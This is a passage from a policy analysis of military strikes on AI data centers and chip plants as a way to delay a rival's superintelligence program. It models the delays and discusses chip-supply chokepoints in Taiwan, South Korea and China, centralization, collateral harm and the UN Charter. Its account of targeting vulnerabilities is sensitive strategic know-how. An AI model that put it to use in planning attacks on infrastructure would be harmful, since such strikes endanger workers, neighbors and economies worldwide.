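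The author also assumes that the defender keeps racing after the attack and spends whatever it takes to keep its original construction schedule. In a footnote, the author concedes that private investors might stop funding the program instead. If the government did not replace their money, every delay in the simulation would be longer.

### What the attacks achieve

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's current compute by attacking only its largest data centers barely changes when it reaches superintelligence, because new chips soon replace the lost ones.

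Closing the supply chain causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacking data centers does. The author thinks that losing the frontier logic and packaging plants would probably remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers were unharmed. Losing TSMC's and SMIC's plants alone would be enough to create this bottleneck.

The delay depends on when the attack happens. Closing the plants works best while AI development is immature. Its effect levels off at about the time the first clear evidence of very powerful models appears, because by then the program has already installed most of the chips it needs. An attacker who wanted an emergency delay at that stage would have to attack data centers instead.

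Attacking both data centers and chip factories has a peak effect that is not much higher, but the effect fades more slowly. A program that loses most of its installed chips depends on new ones again, and the closed factories cannot deliver them. The author expects such an attack to involve at least several dozen sites.

The longest delays come from attacks that continue. In these runs, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month. If the plants are also producing only a tenth of their normal output, the program keeps 1 percent of the new chips it expected. Each additional chip lost adds more delay than the one before. A program with a tenth of its normal compute is 3.3 doublings behind, and one with a hundredth is 6.6 behind.

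| Attack | Delay in the simulation | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centers only | very short | New chips soon outnumber the lost ones |
| Chip supply chain only | peak nearly ten times as long | Little effect once the program has the chips it needs |
| Both, once | similar peak, but it fades more slowly | The government can give the surviving chips to one project |
| Both, with continued attacks on new data centers | much longer | The attacker has to keep fighting, and software keeps improving |

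### One to five years, or at most three?

The write-up's summary gives roughly one to five years as a rule of thumb for the delay from an attack on compute. In the write-up's scenarios, attacks in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by at most three years.

The two statements seem to cover different attack dates. One to five years is a rough range for attacks at any stage, including early ones, when closing chip plants does the most damage. Three years is the maximum for a late attack, when most of the chips are already running and AI systems are speeding up the research. The author does not say this explicitly, but it fits how the delays change with the attack date.

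The low end of the range looks too high for an attack on data centers alone. If closing the plants delays a program by at most five years, and this is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centers, then attacking data centers delays it by at most a little over six months. If closing the plants delays it by at most three years, the limit for data centers is about four months.

A government that waited for proof that a rival was close to superintelligence should therefore use the lower ceiling. Even that ceiling assumes a very large attack and a victim that does not pool its remaining chips.

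### Giving the surviving chips to one project

In the simulation, centralization means the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the country's surviving compute and of every later delivery. The company then uses all of it for AI research and development. The share of the company's frontier compute that serves customers falls from 37 percent before the attack to about 9 percent.

The author finds that centralizing in the same month as a combined attack nearly cancels the delay. For example, suppose the leading company has 15 of every 100 chips in the country and uses 63 percent of them, about 9.5 chips, for research. An attack destroys 90 of the 100, and the government gives 9 of the remaining 10 to the company, which uses them all for research. The leading project loses only about one twentieth of its research compute, even though the country loses nine tenths of its total compute.

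The result depends heavily on how many chips the company started with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data center AI chips. If the leading company had 10 of the country's 100 chips, its research compute would rise from 6.3 chips to 9 despite the attack. If it had 40, its research compute would fall from about 25 to 9, and centralization would make up for much less of the loss. OpenAI's estimated 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation worldwide would be about 14 to 21 percent of the American total, a range where centralization works well.

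After an attack on the plants alone, centralization can leave the project better off than if nobody had attacked. The company in the example would go from 9.5 research chips to 90, an increase that would otherwise have taken about 29 months with its compute doubling every nine months. So for more than two years, the project would have more compute than planned, even if chip production stopped completely. The author calls such attacks "involuntary industrial policy" and gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that alarms Washington into pooling its chips.

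But a government could pool its chips without being attacked. The author argues that the fears that would lead one state to attack would also lead the other to nationalize its AI industry. If the United States was going to centralize anyway, the attack did not cause the gain from centralizing, and the delay it causes should be measured against a program that already had most of the country's chips. Measured this way, a combined attack keeps nearly its full effect. Whether centralization cancels the delay from an attack therefore depends on what the government would have done without one, which we cannot learn from the simulation.

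China may centralize its AI chips before any attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that Beijing will gather chips into clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more so that at least one Chinese lab comes close to American ones. That would use up the scattered chips China could otherwise pool to recover from an attack, and it would put more of its best compute in a few large sites.

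Pooling the surviving chips would probably take more than a month. An attack on the largest data centers would leave the small ones, so the remaining chips would be scattered among many owners and buildings. Google's chips and Nvidia's also need different software. A lab could fairly soon use scattered chips for small experiments and for running AI systems that do research, but slow connections between sites would hamper a giant training run. Banks, hospitals and the armed forces would also want some of the chips, especially in a war.

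### Better software

Researchers can keep running experiments on the chips that survive, so the program keeps getting more out of the compute it has left.

The table shows how much this matters for a program that needs ten times its current effective compute. It assumes that compute doubles every nine months, that the attack removes 90% of existing chips or 90% of production, and that the plants stay closed. It also assumes that software improves at the same speed with or without an attack.

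| Software improvement per year | Time needed without an attack | Delay if existing chips are lost | Delay if production is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 months | 1 month | 29 months |
| 3-fold | 14 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 100-fold | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2 months | 1 month | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that software improves threefold a year. At that rate, closing the chip plants still delays the program more than destroying data centers does, but better software cuts the delay from 29 months to 8. If software improves a hundredfold a year, the program reaches its target before many new chips would have arrived, so losing data centers causes the longer delay. If the attack removes nine tenths of both data centers and chip production, the delay equals the time the program would have needed without an attack, which is 14 months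 at the threefold rate.

The last row uses a guess from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, written by someone who works on AI safety. The essay's median estimate is a gain of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, if the company goes as fast as possible. This is one person's estimate of something nobody has seen, and it is far above any measured rate.

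The weakest assumption in these calculations is that software keeps improving at the same speed. Once AI systems do the research, they run on the program's chips, so a program that loses nine tenths of its chips loses most of its researchers too. The delays in the table are therefore too short, especially for lost data centers in the bottom rows. Correcting for this would make data centers look even more valuable late in development.

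The main disagreement is over how much losing chips would slow research. If progress is limited by a shortage of chips for experiments, both attacks would cause longer delays than the table suggests. If it is limited by ideas, and AI systems can produce those on a few chips, the delays would be shorter.

### Why timing reverses the ranking

The AI Futures Project's milestones put rough dates on "early" and "late". One milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes as an AI that fully automates software engineering. The takeoff period runs from that milestone to an AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts this period at 18 months for a lab at full speed that uses half of its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety.

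Compute would quadruple in those 18 months, so three quarters of the chips running at the end would not exist at the start. If an attack removed nine tenths of production on the first day of the takeoff, the program would finish with about a third of the compute it had planned. If it removed nine tenths of the existing chips instead, the program would finish with more than three quarters. But one month before the end, closing the plants would reduce the program's final compute by about 7 percent, while losing the data centers would reduce it by more than 80 percent.

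An outside government would not know how much time was left. Within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Under the first forecast, a government in 2026 could still count on several years in which closing chip plants would work, but under the second that window is much shorter.

### Which results depend on fast software

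Two of the simulation's findings depend mainly on the growth of the chip supply and would hold even if software never improved. New chips would still make up for lost data centers, as long as plants kept running and the program could house the chips. Closing the plants early would still delay the program more than attacking data centers, and by a wider margin than in the simulation.

The three-year ceiling depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and better research improves the AI systems in turn. The author says that superintelligence is impossible to deny indefinitely "so long as an intelligence explosion dynamic holds". If the feedback turns out to be weak, the program needs far more chips to reach its goal, and a long closure of the plants could delay it by much more than three years. A late attack on data centers would also be less urgent, because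 the last year before superintelligence would look much like the year before it.

If software improves faster than the author assumes, all the delays would be shorter, and closing chip plants would stop being useful sooner. In the extreme case, the leading project might already have enough chips by the time anyone first saw the danger. Only an attack on installed compute would then slow it, and the delay would be short.

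### What the simulation leaves out

The author models little besides chips, and leaves out memory plants because closing the logic and packaging plants would already stop most production. This omission probably matters little for a program supplied by Nvidia. It matters more for China, because high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than logic does. Losing some of SMIC's logic capacity might reduce China's output of finished chips only slightly, while losing CXMT's memory lines could reduce it a lot.

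The supply chain results also hold only if the plants stay closed for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a new chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, though recent TSMC projects suggest somewhat less. A closure as short as those after past accidents would barely delay superintelligence.

These delay estimates also leave out the loss of staff. A war could scatter a lab's researchers or a fab's engineers, or send some of them into the army, which would lengthen the delay. War damage to power grids, ports and public finances would also lengthen it, for new data centers and new plants alike.

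Stealing a model would shorten the delay. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a finished model is a set of files, and they think China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. A country that had lost most of its chips would then need only enough to run the stolen model, which takes far less compute than developing one. The simulation measures how long a program needs to train its own system, so it would overestimate the delay for a country that is good at espionage.

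Politics could shorten or lengthen the delay. An attacked government might shorten it by funding a crash program larger than anything private companies had planned. But voters might blame the AI companies for the war, or the government might decide that a treaty is cheaper than rebuilding, and the delay would then have little to do with chips.

### Other estimates

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models. A program that has lost nine tenths of both its chips and its supply is in the position of the weaker side, so this rule of thumb gives a delay of one to two years. That agrees with the 14 months in the table for threefold software progress. However, the rule is not derived from a model, and it describes two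 countries that quickly learn from each other's advances. An attacked country might lose some of its access to the other's advances.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) points to longer delays, though it models an ordinary slowdown in spending, not an attack. It measures progress by the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. If compute grows half as fast, task length does too.

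The paper applies this to OpenAI's compute spending since 2018 and the company's own forecast to 2030, in which spending grows more slowly. In this model, the slowdown alone delays an AI that can do month-long tasks by four years, from 2029 to 2033. These dates come from a forecast made in November 2025, and the paper calls the scenario primarily illustrative. Taken literally, the model implies that a program would stop improving if its compute stopped growing. The paper notes that its assumption is contestable and rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. Such a takeoff keeps delays short in the strike simulation.

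*Agreements Have a Clock* describes how installed compute keeps growing while a lab voluntarily pauses, so the lab reaches each later level of capability with more compute. Something similar could happen to a program that lost its data centers while the chip plants kept running. Its researchers would have had months to think, and they would return to newer chips. Progress could then be faster than before the attack, which would reduce the total delay. A program whose plants had closed would not get this boost.

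The strike simulation, *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* all take their assumptions about the takeoff from the AI Futures Project, so an error there would affect all three. No frontier developer has lost most of its compute. Yandex came closest, and by its own account it got its supercomputers out intact. The effect of centralization is the least tested part of these estimates, since no government has yet taken over a country's AI chips and given them to one company.

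### What the time would be worth

The simulation paper gives reasons to doubt that time gained by force would be of much use. An attacker who fears losing control of AI wants the time for safety research. But the attacked state would probably spread its program across hardened sites, put it under military or intelligence supervision, and prioritize capabilities that could defeat the attacker. An attacker who fears domination has a similar problem, because the attacked state may still win the race and would now see the attacker as a mortal threat.

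Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three claims, one of which is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. A state that believes this gains from a delay only if it can catch up or reach an agreement before the delay ends.

Catching up would be especially hard for China. According to the simulation study, a Chinese attack on the American program is almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy many more sites with armed forces less able to operate far from home. Closing the plants that supply American companies would also cut off the Nvidia chips that China buys or smuggles. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China would end up further behind than it was before the attack.

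The author acknowledges the argument that a government convinced that catastrophe was months away might still prefer a year of delay, even a bad one, to none. But the author concludes that attacks on compute cannot hold off superintelligence permanently, and would rather see research into whether cyberattacks or sanctions could deter a program, since governments know just as little about how well those work.

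## What if the chip plants are in a third country?

An attack on the plants that supply American data centers would fall mostly on Taiwan and South Korea, whose AI programs the attacker has no particular wish to stop, while an attack on a data center would usually hit the United States itself. China makes some of its own chips, so cutting off its supply would mean attacking China, its foreign suppliers, or both. The attacker may also depend on the plants it would be destroying.

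### Where each program's chips come from

Almost every chip in an American frontier program passes through Taiwan. In December 2026 TSMC still made nearly all of its newest, 2-nanometer chips on the island, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*, which cites CNBC. TSMC also makes processors in Arizona, but as of early 2026 they had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

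The high-bandwidth memory comes largely from South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung. The third manufacturer, Micron, is American but has made most of its memory of this kind in Taiwan and Japan. A long halt in Taiwan alone would stop production of most American AI chips, and a halt in South Korea alone would stop a large part of it.

China's supply is harder to cut because it comes from both domestic and foreign plants. Even its domestic chips have included foreign parts. Until 2024 Huawei got large numbers of processors from TSMC through an intermediary, and it stockpiled South Korean memory before the United States restricted those sales.

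| Place | What it supplies to American programs | What it supplies to Chinese programs |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | most processors and most advanced packaging | Nvidia chips, bought or smuggled |
| South Korea | most high-bandwidth memory | the memory in those Nvidia chips, and Huawei's old stockpile |
| China | few AI chips, but some electrical equipment for data centers | Huawei's processors, and the first domestic high-bandwidth memory |
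| United States | chip designs, machines and some processors | designs, and machines that Chinese plants bought before the export controls |
| Netherlands and Japan | lithography machines, other equipment and materials | older machines, and materials |

### What the attacker would lose

If China closed Taiwan's plants to slow the American program, it would lose its own supply of Nvidia chips and the Taiwanese chips it uses in phones, cars and factories. Huawei would keep producing chips, however. The United States would lose far more AI chips than China, because it receives most new ones.

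Closing the plants would not be enough for China to catch up. American companies owned roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies about 1 million. If every delivery to American companies stopped and Huawei kept making chips at its 2025 rate, Chinese companies would have about 2 million two years later. At three times that rate they would have about 4 million, still less than a third of the American total. Closing the plants would stop the gap from growing, which might be enough for a government that fears what American companies could build with the next 50 million chips, but would do little for one that wants the lead itself.

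If Taiwan's chip plants closed, China's own loss would depend on how many foreign chips it can get in peacetime. American rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI processors for Chinese companies, and Chinese policy favors local suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that Beijing's localization policies will keep pushing foreign suppliers out of the Chinese market. The American rules and Beijing's policies both reduce what China would lose from a closure.

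Stratechery concludes from this that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board", which its missiles could do without an invasion. The essay recommends selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Huawei order from TSMC, so that China has something to lose, while banning sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, arguing that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies, and that exports expand the computing power the Chinese Communist Party can use against American interests.

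The main question is whether dependence on chips would restrain a government that already feared for its survival. It might restrain one that was merely falling behind. But in the situation Stratechery describes, China would have to accept permanent American dominance to keep its chip supply, and a few million H200s seem minor by comparison. Those chips would also bring the Chinese program closer to the capabilities that worry Washington.

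The United States is in almost the opposite position. It has no reason to strike Taiwan to keep chips from China, because it can forbid the sale. It would have to attack SMIC and the Chinese memory makers instead. They supply almost nothing to American AI programs, so the United States would directly lose almost no AI chips. But China could retaliate by closing the Taiwanese and South Korean plants, and the United States would then lose several million chips a quarter while depriving China of far fewer. This makes a strike on Chinese fabs a bad choice unless Washington is confident that Beijing won't respond in kind, or already assumes that Taiwan's output is lost.

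A government that feared AI itself, and not any particular rival, might see a reason to close the shared plants. Closing them would slow the leading programs in both countries at once, which no attack on one country's data centers could do. But the Chinese plants would stay open, and no government has suggested that it would accept such a loss to its own economy to slow AI.

### The debate over destroying TSMC

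Since 2021, strategists have debated deliberately destroying Taiwan's plants, but to deter a Chinese invasion or keep China from taking over the plants if it did invade, rather than to delay an AI program. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, argues that China's military could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened, so an American threat to fight is losing credibility. It proposes instead to convince Beijing that even a successful invasion would leave China worse off.

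"Broken Nest," a paper on deterring China from invading Taiwan, mainly proposes that Taiwan and the United States plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" that would begin with destroying TSMC's facilities. China would lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a war, and its high-tech industries would stop. The paper cites a figure that China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. It also proposes that Taiwan publicize plans to hit chip plants on the mainland, and that the United States and its allies prepare sanctions on chip exports to China. As a precedent, it cites Sweden's threat during the Second World War to destroy the iron mines that Nazi Germany depended on.

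McKinney and Harris recognize that the threat works only if Beijing believes it. They suggest a mechanism that would trigger automatically once an invasion was confirmed, and a plan to evacuate the engineers. They admit the Taiwanese would find the strategy unappealing. When an American congressman mentioned the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defense minister replied that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities.

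The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* gives three reasons against making the threat. China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, and any leader who ordered an invasion would already have accepted the economic cost. The threat also helps Chinese propaganda, as when China's foreign minister accused Washington in 2023 of a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". And China would gain little by capturing the plants, because they need American and allied machines, parts and technical support, which the United States could withhold.

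The last argument probably overstates how fast a cutoff would work. American suppliers withdrew staff from advanced Chinese fabs after the October 2022 export controls, but SMIC still makes processors for Huawei with equipment it bought earlier. Taiwan's newest plants would probably fail sooner, because they rely on extreme-ultraviolet machines, which need far more outside support than SMIC's. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason doubt that governments could keep up effective sanctions after an invasion, since these would damage everybody's economies. They are just as skeptical of the threat to destroy the plants. If Washington advised Taipei to do it, the Taiwanese might take this as a hint that little direct help was coming.

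Eric Chan of the US Air Force objected that the loss of both countries' chip industries would be minor next to the other costs of a war. Roger Cliff of the Army War College largely agrees. In a podcast also called *Broken Nest*, Cliff (2022) points out that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and would almost certainly stop. He still thinks any extra cost helps deterrence a little, as long as the United States doesn't rely on it. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's missiles need advanced chips, so destroying TSMC would weaken the island's own defense.

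A few people think China might gain from the destruction. In Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*, the analyst Claus Aasholm puts Taiwan at 22 percent of world chip capacity, South Korea at 28 percent and China at 12 percent. He says China's share would jump to about a third without Taiwan and South Korea, though he calls this only a scenario. His own figures give 24 percent (12 out of the remaining 50), so he may be counting on further Chinese growth. The figures also cover chips of every kind, not just those used for AI.

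If Chan and Cliff are right that chips hardly affect Beijing's decision about Taiwan, China's need for TSMC would do little to protect the plants once a war over the island began. The loss of chips and trade would count for more if Beijing were considering a strike only to slow American AI, because it would gain no territory or place in national history from such a strike.

### Would the plants stop in any war?

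Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force because an invasion would make its factories inoperable. The factories depend on daily contact with suppliers and customers in Europe, Japan and the United States. On this view, any serious war over Taiwan would close the plants, even if nobody set out to destroy them.

The 2026 war in the Gulf tested a small part of this claim. Taiwan generates nearly half of its electricity from imported natural gas and buys helium and bromine from the Middle East. Zuhair's *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a ‘Black Swan’ For Chips* reports that in the third week of the war, Barclays analysts warned that power and raw materials could become a problem for chipmakers. Taiwan reportedly had 11 days of gas, and TSMC uses more than a tenth of the island's electricity.

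The plants kept running, and TSMC reported in its October 2026 earnings call that third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, up 16 percent from the previous quarter. Taiwan could still buy fuel elsewhere in 2026, but it could not do so if hostile ships surrounded it, so the Gulf war provides little evidence of how the plants would fare in a war at home. It does suggest that chipmakers can withstand more disruption than the first alarming reports imply.

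If the plants would close anyway, destroying them mainly prolongs the closure. An intact plant with its staff and suppliers available could resume production within weeks or months of a ceasefire, probably before an AI program had lost more compute from the closure than it would from an attack on its data centers. A short war that left the plants standing would therefore delay the program less than one might expect from the economic shock.

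### Blockade and export controls

A naval blockade would reduce the flow of chips without anyone firing at a plant. China could blockade Taiwan more easily than any other country. Unless China also closed the airspace, finished AI chips could still leave by air because they are light and valuable, so the blockade would do more by keeping out fuel, chemicals and machine parts. Production would fall gradually as reserves ran down.

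The attacker can lift a blockade, which gives it something to bargain with and makes a blockade less drastic than bombing. But that also limits the delay, since production can resume when the ships leave. A blockade is still an act of force against a third party and could lead to war with the United States. While it lasted, it would also deprive China of the same chips as a strike would.

Blockading China would achieve much less. Its AI chip plants are on its own soil, and fuel, materials and smuggled chips can cross its land borders.

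Export controls can single out one country, unlike a blockade of Taiwan or a strike on its plants. According to CNAS, when uncertainty over the rules stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. The shift did not reduce world chip production. Export controls are therefore better than destroying the plant for a government worried about a rival's relative position, but for one worried about AI development anywhere, the controls change only who gets the chips.

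Export controls depend on the cooperation of the countries where the plants are. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in 2025, and the Dutch government decides what ASML may sell. Both governments help carry out the controls, while a strike on the plants in Taiwan would harm Taiwan.

The evidence that export controls work is fairly good but mixed. China's share of world AI compute has been falling, and Huawei can't get enough memory. But some of the decline has other causes, such as smaller budgets and Beijing's pressure on companies to buy domestic chips. Smuggling also weakens the controls, and they encourage China to build the plants that would make it immune to them.

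China has no comparable control over American processors, but it refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths and has restricted exports of both during trade disputes. It also supplies electrical equipment to American data centers. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that nearly half of planned American projects may face delay or cancellation because of shortages of grid capacity and components, and that developers are importing transformers, switchgear and batteries, some of them from China. By withholding this equipment, China could slow the growth of the American compute stock without attacking a chip plant. The delay would probably be modest, because American buyers could find other suppliers in time. The Asia Group, a consulting firm, notes that South Korea also supplies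 transformers to the American market.

### Data centers abroad

The same problem arises with data centers when a company builds them outside its own country. Iran's drones damaged American computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026 without touching American territory. An attacker afraid of striking the United States would risk less by hitting such sites. The host country's air defenses protect them, and its people live next to them.

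Attacking data centers abroad would do little at present to slow an American program, because nearly three quarters of planned AI capacity is in the United States. But the share abroad could grow. CNAS calls chip exports to allies critical because American companies need more data center capacity than they can get at home. The Carnegie Endowment finds that investors care more about how quickly a site can be powered and running than about energy prices or tax breaks, which favors any country that can connect a site quickly. If the government completes all 5 gigawatts of the Emirati campus in some form, the campus would equal about a tenth of the AI capacity that companies worldwide have disclosed plans for by 2030. Its first gigawatt could hold around a million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

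Chinese companies also rent computing power from foreign-owned data centers abroad. The United States has little need for force against them, because most of the chips are American designs and Washington can restrict further sales to the owner or press it to end the contract. A strike on a data center in Malaysia that rented chips to a Chinese lab would harm a country the United States has no conflict with, and the lab could soon rent elsewhere.

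### Plants at home

Taiwan's role in the supply chain is slowly shrinking. TSMC's second plant in Arizona should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027 (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). The third is due to receive equipment in September 2027, and work on the site of the fourth had begun by July 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). The company now plans 12 fabs and packaging plants there for $265 billion, and is also considering Texas.

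In 2025, when its plan for Arizona was smaller, TSMC said the state would eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips. President Trump has spoken of the United States reaching 50 percent of the chip market. According to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026), Taiwan's economy minister answered that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, counting advanced packaging, and that the United States would never match that number however much it built. In October, TSMC said it planned 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Taiwan's government wants the newest processes to stay in Taiwan at first.

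A share of 30 percent would still matter a great deal. Under the stock-and-flow arithmetic, if plants making a share p of the chips stay closed, the delay can never exceed:

T × log<sub>2</sub>(1 / (1 − p))

If Taiwan closed while Arizona kept making 30 percent of the chips, the ceiling on the delay would be about 16 months with a nine-month doubling time, compared with 30 months if nine tenths of the chips were lost. American companies normally get about 72 percent of the world's AI compute. If they took all of Arizona's output, they would keep roughly two fifths of their normal supply, and the ceiling would be about 11 months. Better software would shorten all of these delays.

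The calculation assumes that packaging and memory production would also continue, but today they wouldn't. TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Joseph Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). SK Hynix plans to stack and package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from 2029, but the memory chips themselves would still come largely from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho. Until the last years of the decade, an attacker could probably delay most American AI chips by stopping production in Taiwan or South Korea, even if Arizona's fabs kept running.

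China is also building its own chip plants, though it will probably still be short of memory in 2028. As its memory production grows, export controls will become less effective, and a government that still wanted to stop China's supply would have only the plants in China left to target.

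## Who else would be harmed, and what does the law of armed conflict say?

A strike on a data center mostly hurts the people and companies using its computers. A strike on a chip plant endangers its workers and neighbors, and over the following months it hurts almost everybody who buys products that contain chips.

### Workers and neighbors

A running data center usually needs only a few dozen to a few hundred people. Russian media reported no injuries among staff after Ukraine's first two strikes on Yandex in October 2026, according to UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*. Yandex also reported no staff injuries after the strike in Vladimir, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). Unfinished sites are more crowded because building a gigawatt campus can take thousands of workers.

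Ukraine's strikes on warehouses that summer killed far more people. In one night in July, drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, killing eight employees and injuring more than 70. The lawyer Davit Khachatryan, in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), records seven more deaths by mid-August. (The Lieber Institute is West Point's center for the law of war.)

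Like those warehouses, a chip plant has many more people inside than a data center does. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan. A large fab needs thousands of workers, in shifts around the clock, so an attacker could not choose a time when the building was empty.

Taiwan's main plants are also close to cities, some with more than a million people. Fabs use acids, solvents and gases, some poisonous or flammable, so a fire could threaten people outside the site. A burning data center also gives off dangerous smoke, but it holds fewer hazardous chemicals. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people a chemical release from a fab would harm. The plant fires in Japan and China described earlier caused no reported deaths, but those were accidents at plants whose safety systems were mostly intact.

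### When shared computers fail

The strikes in the Gulf in March 2026 caused outages at banks, payment platforms and consumer apps across the region, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) points out that even companies with copies of their systems in two of Amazon's zones could lose service, because several zones failed at once.

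The Russian outages in October affected more parts of daily life. More than 80 Yandex services failed, according to Fakti's *The attacks by the Ukrainian Armed Forces on Yandex data centers*, and users in neighboring countries had problems too. The websites of Russian Railways, major banks and state media went down. NewsX's *Russians Lose Access to Homes, Bank Accounts, Taxi Bookings and Food Delivery* reports that some people could not pay for food or rent, and others could not enter their apartment buildings because the electronic keys stopped working. The government's online services and some court hearings also had technical failures.

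None of these accounts reports a death caused by an outage. Most people affected lost time, money or data. A strike on a site that served hospitals or water systems could do much more harm, and an attacker may not know which customers a building serves. The harm depends heavily on which customers happen to be there. A 2021 fire at a French data center, unrelated to war, took down more than 3.6 million web pages.

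Attacking a site that only trains AI would cause almost no outages that day, since no bank or ministry depends on a model still in training. But few large sites are clearly used only for training. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that two of the Yandex sites handled both AI and everyday cloud services. The one in Sasovo had tens of thousands of servers besides its supercomputers. Developers also use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. If a developer lost its training chips, it might replace them with chips that serve paying customers, so the attack would affect those customers indirectly.

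### The cost of losing Taiwan's chips

The 2021 chip shortage gives some idea of what happens when chips run out, though worldwide chip production grew that year. Carmakers built about 7.7 million fewer vehicles than planned and lost about $210 billion in sales, according to the consultancy AlixPartners. ResMed, which makes breathing machines, could not get enough chips to meet demand from patients.

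Cars and medical devices mostly use older kinds of chip, so an attack that closed only the frontier logic and packaging plants would first reduce the supply of phones, computers and servers. But an attack on Taiwan would probably also disrupt the plants there that make older chips, because they depend on the same ports, power grid and suppliers. Shipping companies and insurers might also avoid the island altogether.

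The most widely cited cost estimates come from the Boston Consulting Group with the Semiconductor Industry Association, the research firm Rhodium Group, Bloomberg Economics, and Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence. They differ mainly because they cover different events.

| Source | Event | Estimated cost | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's contract chipmakers stop for a year | $490 billion | lost sales of electronic devices |
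| Rhodium Group, 2022 | China blockades Taiwan | more than $2 trillion | economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion in sales by companies that use chips; excludes sanctions and any military response |
| Avril Haines, 2023 | TSMC stops production | $600 billion to more than $1 trillion a year, for several years | worldwide effects of the missing chips |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | China and the United States go to war over Taiwan | about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output | missing chips, blocked shipping, sanctions and financial panic |

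The Boston Consulting Group and Haines come closest to describing an attack on the plants alone. Their figures suggest a loss of roughly half a trillion to a trillion dollars a year, though lost sales overstate lost output because they count the same components more than once. All four estimates are also out of date, since TSMC's quarterly revenue more than doubled between the third quarters of 2022 and 2026.

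No comparable estimate exists for data centers. The first phase of the Emirati campus works out to about $30 billion per million H100-equivalents. At that price, replacing half of the chips that American companies owned at the end of 2025, along with their buildings, would cost about $200 billion. The owners and their investors would bear most of that one-time loss. Closed chip plants would cause a loss every year until they reopened, and much of it would fall on people in countries with no part in the dispute.

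### Whether a state may use force at all

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force, while the law of armed conflict governs how states fight and binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Most lawyers who have written about the data center strikes discuss only the law of armed conflict. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explicitly set the Charter aside in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. But the Charter would be the bigger obstacle for a state at peace with its rival.

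Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The Security Council can authorize force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto the authorization. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and neither training a model nor making a chip is an armed attack. The attacker would have to claim self-defense against an attack that had not yet happened.

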